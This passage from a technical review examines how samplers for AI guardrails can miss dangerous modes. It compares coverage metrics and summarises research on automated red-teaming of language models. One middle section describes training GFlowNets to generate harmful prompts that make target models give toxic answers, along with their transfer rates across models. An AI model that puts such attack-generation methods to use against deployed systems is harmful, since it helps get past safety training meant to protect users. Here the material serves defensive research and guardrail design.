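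Research on guardrails has not filled the gap. In the ten-option experiment, Bengio and colleagues checked all 1,024 strings, so they needed no sampler. In the 2026 safety case, they set out what the Explainer must do but do not report testing one. *Latent Coherence* tests the probability judgments of existing language models without training any.

A direct test would take little compute. Researchers have already compared on-policy and off-policy training on causal graphs with five variables. There are only about 29,000 such graphs, so a program could compute the posterior probability and harm score of every one, list the catastrophic modes and check the sampler's draws against the list.

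### How a sampler can look good while missing a mode

The simplest measure is recall, the share of known modes that the sampler draws from at least once. It requires a target with planted modes. Kim and colleagues, for example, tested adaptive teachers on a target with 25 peaks placed on a five-by-five grid, so they knew where every mode was. Recall ignores proportions. A sampler that draws D once in 10,000 times counts as having found it, even though D makes up 23.5 percent of the tilted target. Researchers therefore also compare each mode's share of the draws with its share of the target.

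*Beyond ELBOs* (2024), a large comparison of samplers, introduces entropic mode coverage, a score that uses prior knowledge of the modes to summarise how evenly the draws spread over them. An even spread is the right goal only when the modes have equal weight. A guardrail's designers also rarely have the list of catastrophic modes that the score requires, and if they had one, they could examine those modes without a sampler.

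Diversity scores can be computed without such a list. The usual score is the average distance between pairs of sampled texts, with each text represented as a vector. Yun and colleagues instead assign each text to a category and count a pair as 1 if the categories differ and 0 if they match, so the average is the probability that two random draws belong to different categories.

Other measures concern the total, Z. For each draw, the program can compute

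log R(θ) + Σ log P_B − Σ log P_F

where the sums run over the steps of the trajectory. With a perfect sampler, this equals log Z on every draw. With an imperfect one, the average over the sampler's own draws is a lower bound on log Z, and the average over draws from the target is an upper bound. (The literature calls them the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and the evidence upper bound, or EUBO.) If each hypothesis has a single trajectory, then

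lower bound = log Z − KL(s ‖ q)

upper bound = log Z + KL(q ‖ s)

where s is the sampler's distribution and q is the target. According to *No Trick, No Treat* (2025), the lower bound reflects how well the sampler concentrates within each mode, and the upper bound reflects whether it covers all the modes.

The program can also weight each draw by its reward divided by its probability and compute the effective sample size. This is the number of equally weighted draws that would give the same information, reported here as a percentage of the actual draws.

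The table applies these measures to four samplers for heating the second tank. A sampler that "misses" a hypothesis gives it a probability of one in a million. All the columns except the last come from samples too small to contain a missed hypothesis. The bounds appear as values of Z, whose true value is 0.0153.

| Sampler | Average harm score | Diversity by kind of injury | Effective sample size | Lower bound | Upper bound |
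|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.63 | 0.45 | 100% | 0.0153 | 0.0153 |
| Misses D and E | 0.51 | 0 | 100% | 0.0107 | 0.45 |
| Draws C and D equally, misses the rest | 0.75 | 0.50 | 84% | 0.0114 | 0.10 |
| Draws only E | 1.00 | 0 | 100% | 0.0010 | above 1 |

The sampler that draws C and D equally never samples the gas-leak hypothesis, yet it scores better than the correct sampler on both average harm and diversity. The sampler that draws only E has a perfect harm score but misses more than 93 percent of the target.

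The effective sample size is no more reliable. The sampler that misses D and E draws A, B and C in the right proportions, so its draws all have the same weight and it scores 100 percent. If the calculation included D and E, the score would be below 0.002 percent. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) uses only this measure in part of its evaluation, though it notes that the measure may not fully capture mode collapse.

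The lower bound has the same weakness, because someone who doesn't know the true total has no reason to doubt a value of 0.0107. *On scalable and efficient training of diffusion samplers* warns that a sampler can collapse onto a few modes and still earn a high reward. *Beyond ELBOs* attributes this collapse to the reverse KL divergence, which, like on-policy training, gives almost no weight to modes the sampler doesn't draw.

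The upper bound does reveal the omission, since it is about 40 times the lower bound for the sampler that misses D and E. However, as *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) points out, computing it requires unbiased samples from the target. A benchmark's designers can draw these samples because they built the target, but a guardrail's designers trained the sampler because they couldn't draw them. If they estimate the upper bound by reweighting the sampler's own draws, D and E are missed again and the estimate is 0.0107.

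The choice of target also matters for evaluation. Suppose a sampler trained on the plain posterior gives D and E a probability of one in a million each and is otherwise correct. Measured against the posterior, its upper bound is too high by only 0.035 nats, because D and E hold 0.5 percent of the posterior. Against the harm-tilted target, the bound is too high by 3.4 nats. A posterior sampler can therefore pass a strict coverage test without ever drawing the two most dangerous hypotheses, so its designers should measure it against the tilted target even if they trained it on a different one.

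Some partial checks work without draws from the target. The rewards of any set of distinct hypotheses can't add up to more than the total over all hypotheses. If an engineer supplies D, the rewards of A, B, C and D sum to 0.0143, so the designers know that a sampler with a learned total of 0.0107 is wrong, even if they don't know the true total.

A guardrail with a Predictor can also compare its direct answer with the average over the Explainer's hypotheses. *Latent Coherence* explains that the two agree if the probabilities obey the law of total probability, P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z), where z ranges over the possible explanations. If the Explainer proposes only A and B, the average is 0.0017. A direct answer near 0.0153 would show that an explanation is missing. The check fails if the Predictor has the same knowledge gap as the Explainer.

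Bengio and colleagues set a stricter standard in their 2026 safety case. They count a prediction as a failure of caution at level ρ if the system gives a probability below ρ/2 when the exact posterior gives more than ρ, or makes the equivalent mistake near 1. With ρ = 0.01, an estimate of 0.0017 fails, because the correct value is above 0.01 and the estimate is below 0.005. They want the share of failures to shrink towards zero as training continues. That share depends on which queries the designers test. If one query in 10,000 concerns a dangerous action, a system could fail on all of those queries and still have a failure rate of 0.01 percent. The exact posterior is also unavailable outside small test problems.

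### Harmful prompts for language models

Red-teamers look for prompts that make a language model give harmful answers, so that its developers can train it to refuse them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained a GFlowNet to write such prompts. Its reward is

R(x) = p_ref(x)^(1/T₁) × h(x)^(1/T₂)

Here x is a prompt, p_ref(x) is the probability that an ordinary language model would write it, and h(x) is a classifier's toxicity score for the target model's answers. T₁ and T₂ are temperatures. This is a harm-tilted target, with 1/T₁ and 1/T₂ corresponding to α and β in the tempered form p^α h^β.

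The sampled prompts are very different from explanations of data. No prompt is true or false, and the plausibility term measures how natural a prompt sounds, not how well a theory fits the evidence. Red-teamers can also test a prompt by running the target model, whereas an engineer can't safely test hypothesis B by heating the tank. A smaller difference is that Lee and colleagues average the logarithm of the toxicity over several answers, which gives a geometric mean. If one of two answers scores 1 and the other scores 0.0001, the prompt's score is 0.01, while the ordinary average is about 0.5. A guardrail needs the ordinary average, because an action that causes an accident half the time is extremely dangerous.

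The two temperatures proved hard to balance. Lee and colleagues show three prompts that all score close to the maximum for toxicity but have log-plausibility terms of about −83, −88 and −26. The target makes the third more than 10²⁴ times as likely to be drawn as either of the others, although all three are grammatical. Lowering T₂ would put more weight on harm, but the sampler would then tend to write unnatural text that exploits flaws in the classifier. When they trained the GFlowNet with eleven values of T₂ between 0.01 and 1, equivalent to harm exponents between 100 and 1, it either lost much of its diversity or wrote far fewer harmful prompts, depending on the value.

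To solve this, the researchers added a second stage of training. During the first stage, about half of the training examples came from the network, sometimes sampled at a raised or lowered temperature, and half from a replay buffer. The program saved every prompt whose toxicity and plausibility both exceeded set thresholds. In the second stage, the researchers started again from the original language model and trained it to imitate the saved prompts, weighting each equally. The results then depended much less on T₂.

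Each method was first trained against Gemma 2B, a small Google model with safety training, and each method's prompts were then tried on ten other models. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced a toxic answer. REINFORCE and PPO are standard reinforcement learning methods, and the PPO version included a bonus for novelty.

| Training method | Gemma 2B | Ten other models |
|---|---|---|
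| REINFORCE | 98.5% | 0% on nine, 90.8% on one |
| PPO with novelty bonus | 0% | 0% on all |
| GFlowNet, first stage only | 11.6% | 4.5% to 43.6% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85.2% | 22.9% to 77.2% |

REINFORCE is a real example of the sampler that draws only E. It had the highest average harm of any method on the model it trained against, but it had collapsed onto nearly identical prompts, which failed on nine of the ten other models. The PPO version shows that diversity scores can mislead in the opposite way. In a similar test against Llama 2, it scored 0.85 for diversity, compared with 0.68 for the two-stage GFlowNet, but it found no prompts above the thresholds, while the GFlowNet saved 9,021.

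The first stage alone did well against older models without safety training but much worse against safety-trained models. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety training leaves very few prompts with a useful reward. A guardrail may have the same problem, because most explanations of a plant's records probably make any given action look harmless.

However, the second stage changes the target, so the sampler no longer draws in proportion to plausibility times harm. It ignores differences in harm above the thresholds, much as a pass/fail harm score does, and it ignores differences in plausibility too. Each hypothesis's share of the draws depends instead on how many variants of it the first stage happened to save. If the program had saved one copy each of C, D and E, each would get a third of the draws, and the wait for a 95 percent chance of finding E would fall from 45 draws to 8. But if it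 had saved 90 variants of C and 5 each of D and E, C would get 90 percent of the draws. This is acceptable when searching for the worst plausible case, but a guardrail that estimates an average would have to reweight the draws.

Against Llama 2, the first stage took about 42 hours and the second only about 2, compared with 127 hours for REINFORCE and 103 for PPO. The second stage also makes the sampler easier to adapt to a new target model. Lee and colleagues rescored the saved prompts against the new model and repeated only the second stage, which worked considerably better than reusing the old sampler. This is good evidence for rescoring a buffer of old hypotheses when an agent proposes a new action, although a new action may change the harm scores much more than a new language model does.

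### Modes that the first search leaves out

The two-stage GFlowNet still missed whole categories of harm. In Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues change the reward during training to counter the collapse into a single category. At regular intervals, they train the target model to refuse the prompts found so far, which lowers the reward for those prompts and others like them. They then reset the sampler to the original language model, empty its replay buffer and restart the search. After the last round, they train a final sampler on the prompts from all the rounds.

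To measure what each method had missed, the paper trained one copy of the target model on each method's prompts and attacked it with the other method's prompts. About 31 percent of the prompts from Active Attacks got past the model trained on the plain GFlowNet's prompts, compared with 0.07 percent in the reverse test. The paper's headline improvement of more than 400 times is the ratio of these two numbers, and it is large mostly because the denominator is tiny. The 31 percent is more informative because it shows that the plain GFlowNet had missed a large set of harmful prompts that another search could find with the same number of reward evaluations.

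The same test would suit a guardrail, whose designers could train two samplers in different ways and check what probability each assigns to the catastrophic hypotheses the other generates. The test doesn't require a list of modes or samples from the target distribution. It reveals only modes that at least one sampler finds, so the samplers should differ as much as possible in their starting points and training data.

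In another comparison, Yun and colleagues attacked four target models with prompts from every method. The models resisted 40 percent of the attacks before training, 91 percent after training on the GFlowNet's prompts and 99.7 percent after training on those from Active Attacks. The extra rounds added 1 hour and 18 minutes to a 22.5-hour run. Diversity stopped rising after five rounds, which the researchers take to mean that a few rounds are enough to cover the distribution. It could also mean that a sampler that starts from the same language model every time could not reach the remaining modes.

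A guardrail's training program can lower the reward of hypotheses it has already found and search again, but it is hard to choose how far to extend the reduction. When a language model learns to refuse one prompt, it usually refuses similar ones too, so the whole mode loses its reward. The world can't be trained to refuse a hypothesis, so the program has to lower the reward of similar hypotheses itself. If it lowered the reward of only the saved variants of hypothesis C, the next sampler could find variants with slightly different decomposition temperatures. Methods such as Adaptive Complementary Exploration avoid this by lowering the reward wherever an earlier sampler already assigns enough probability.

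The harm terms also differ. Yun and colleagues multiply plausibility by an exponential of the average toxicity score, while Lee and colleagues multiply it by a power of the score. With a temperature of 0.1, a rise in the score from 0.001 to 0.01 multiplies the exponential reward by only 1.09 but the power reward by ten billion. The exponential therefore gives a sampler almost no guidance among prompts with scores near zero. But it is less sensitive to errors in those scores, so neither form is better in general.

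Adding computing power does not substitute for changing the search method. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman et al., 2025) speeds up the first stage by running many copies of the sampler at once. Each copy sends its prompts to a shared replay buffer, and a separate processor trains the network on them. Because replaying only high-reward examples can cause collapse, the trainer alternates between examples chosen for their reward and examples from the latest batch. The table shows the results with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, as both attacker and target.

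| Method | Processors | Hours | Diversity | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GFlowNet | 1 | 11.9 | 0.65 | 96.6% |
| Parallel search | 4 | 1.7 | 0.42 | 94.5% |
| Parallel search | 16 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 96.0% |
| Parallel search | 64 | 2.9 | 0.49 | 97.6% |

Going from 4 processors to 64 raised total computing time from about 7 processor-hours to 186 and diversity from 0.42 to 0.49, still well below the ordinary GFlowNet's 0.65. With a larger attacker and target, parallel search was slightly more diverse than the ordinary method, at 0.35 against 0.32. A larger buffer raised its diversity to 0.37, while the share of toxic prompts fell from 98.1 to 94.8 percent. The copies all run recent versions of the same network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that nothing directs the copies to different regions, and suggest assigning regions to them in future work. For a guardrail, this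 design would probably shorten training rather than improve coverage, which is useful if the plant's data change often.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek et al., 2026) reports that GFlowNets for red-teaming are prone to unstable training and mode collapse, and that noisy rewards make the collapse worse. Its method compares prompts in pairs so that the network doesn't have to learn the total, as with the log-variance loss. It also filters out unreliable rewards and adds a term that keeps the sampler from settling on gibberish. The paper reports more effective and more diverse attacks.

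### Failures of vehicles and other physical systems

Engineers who test autonomous systems have a closely related problem. To learn how a system is most likely to fail, they sample conditions that are both probable and harmful. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), an early example, uses a neural network to help estimate the probability that a system's performance falls below a threshold. The sampler follows one gradient towards more probable conditions and another towards worse performance, and adjusts the balance between them. The paper applies this method to a formally verified system under changed conditions, to the design of high-precision rockets and to a comparison of two learned navigation systems.

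Gradients of this kind require a differentiable simulator, which can compute how a small change in the conditions would alter the outcome. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) call this a drawback in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, since many simulators can be run but not differentiated. It would also be a drawback for a guardrail, because adding an arrow to a causal graph is a discrete change.

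Delecki and colleagues sample disturbances, such as errors in a sensor's readings over time. Their target is harm-tilted with a pass/fail score: it equals the probability of the disturbance if the disturbance makes the system fail, and zero otherwise. The main difference from a guardrail is that they know the simulator and the distribution of disturbances exactly. They search for dangerous events within a single model of the world, while a guardrail searches for the model under which an action is dangerous. Their target uses no data, so their experiments don't test what happens when the evidence favours a harmless explanation.

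Since failures are rare, the method approaches them gradually. It trains a diffusion model that takes a desired safety margin as input, starting with ordinary disturbances. In each round, the model generates 10,000 disturbances, the simulator measures their margins, and the program lowers the margin threshold to the batch's median (the 30th percentile for the hardest problem). The program then retrains the model on all disturbances so far whose margins fall below the previous threshold. This lets the model learn from near misses, which a pass/fail score would not distinguish from other safe runs.

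The table describes the five test problems. The last two columns show how much computation plain Monte Carlo sampling required. Delecki and colleagues used this sampling to estimate how often each system fails and to obtain true failures for comparison.

| System | Dimensions | Failure | Training simulations | Monte Carlo simulations | Monte Carlo time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-variable example | 2 | Either of two corners | 50,000 | 10 million | negligible |
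| Pendulum | 100 | Falls to the left or right | 50,000 | 20 million | 3.5 days |
| Road intersection | 96 | Two cars come too close | 100,000 | 6 million | 4.2 days |
| Lunar lander | 400 | Lands outside the pad | 100,000 | 2 billion | 520 days |
| F-16 autopilot | 1,200 | Hits the ground | 100,000 | 10 million | 4.7 days |

The lander fails about once in 1.8 million runs, so 100,000 ordinary simulations would produce 0.06 failures on average. Delecki and colleagues compared their diffusion model with two other methods. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a simple distribution, here a mixture of two bell curves, to the worst samples. Adaptive stress testing trains a reinforcement learning agent to cause failures, and tends to settle on one kind of failure. Delecki and colleagues report that the diffusion model matched the true failures more closely, covered their modes better and needed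 fewer samples.

Measuring coverage requires true failures to compare with, and for the lander these took 520 days of simulation. A guardrail's designers can't spend that long on each action. Even this reference set is incomplete, since 2 billion runs yield only about 1,100 failures. A kind of failure that accounts for one in 10,000 failures would have about an 11 percent chance of appearing in the set. If the sampler missed it, the coverage score would most likely not change.

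The gradual approach can also miss modes, because training stops when half of a batch fails, or 30 percent for the F-16, regardless of how many modes those failures represent. A pendulum is symmetrical, so a sampler that learns to push it over to the left should learn to push it to the right about as easily. In a less symmetrical problem, one mode might be easy to approach through near misses while another has none. Failures from the easy mode could then fill half the batch and end training before the sampler had drawn any from the other. Each round also trains on the previous model's samples without correcting for their probabilities, so an early error in the balance between modes can persist.

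A later experiment with simulated driving is the clearest case in which the failure rate does not reveal such an imbalance. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains a diffusion model to generate sensor noise that causes collisions. For each traffic scenario, it compares more than 1,000 of the model's failures with failures from plain Monte Carlo sampling. Up to 21 percent of the generated noise led to a collision. The diffusion model had a higher failure rate than the cross-entropy method in every scenario except the one called "north".

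In the north scenario, the cross-entropy method drew too few failures from two regions at the edges and far too many from a middle region where failures are relatively rare. An engineer choosing between the methods by failure rate alone would have had no reason to prefer the diffusion model in this scenario. The distortion showed up only when the researchers plotted the samples beside the true failures.
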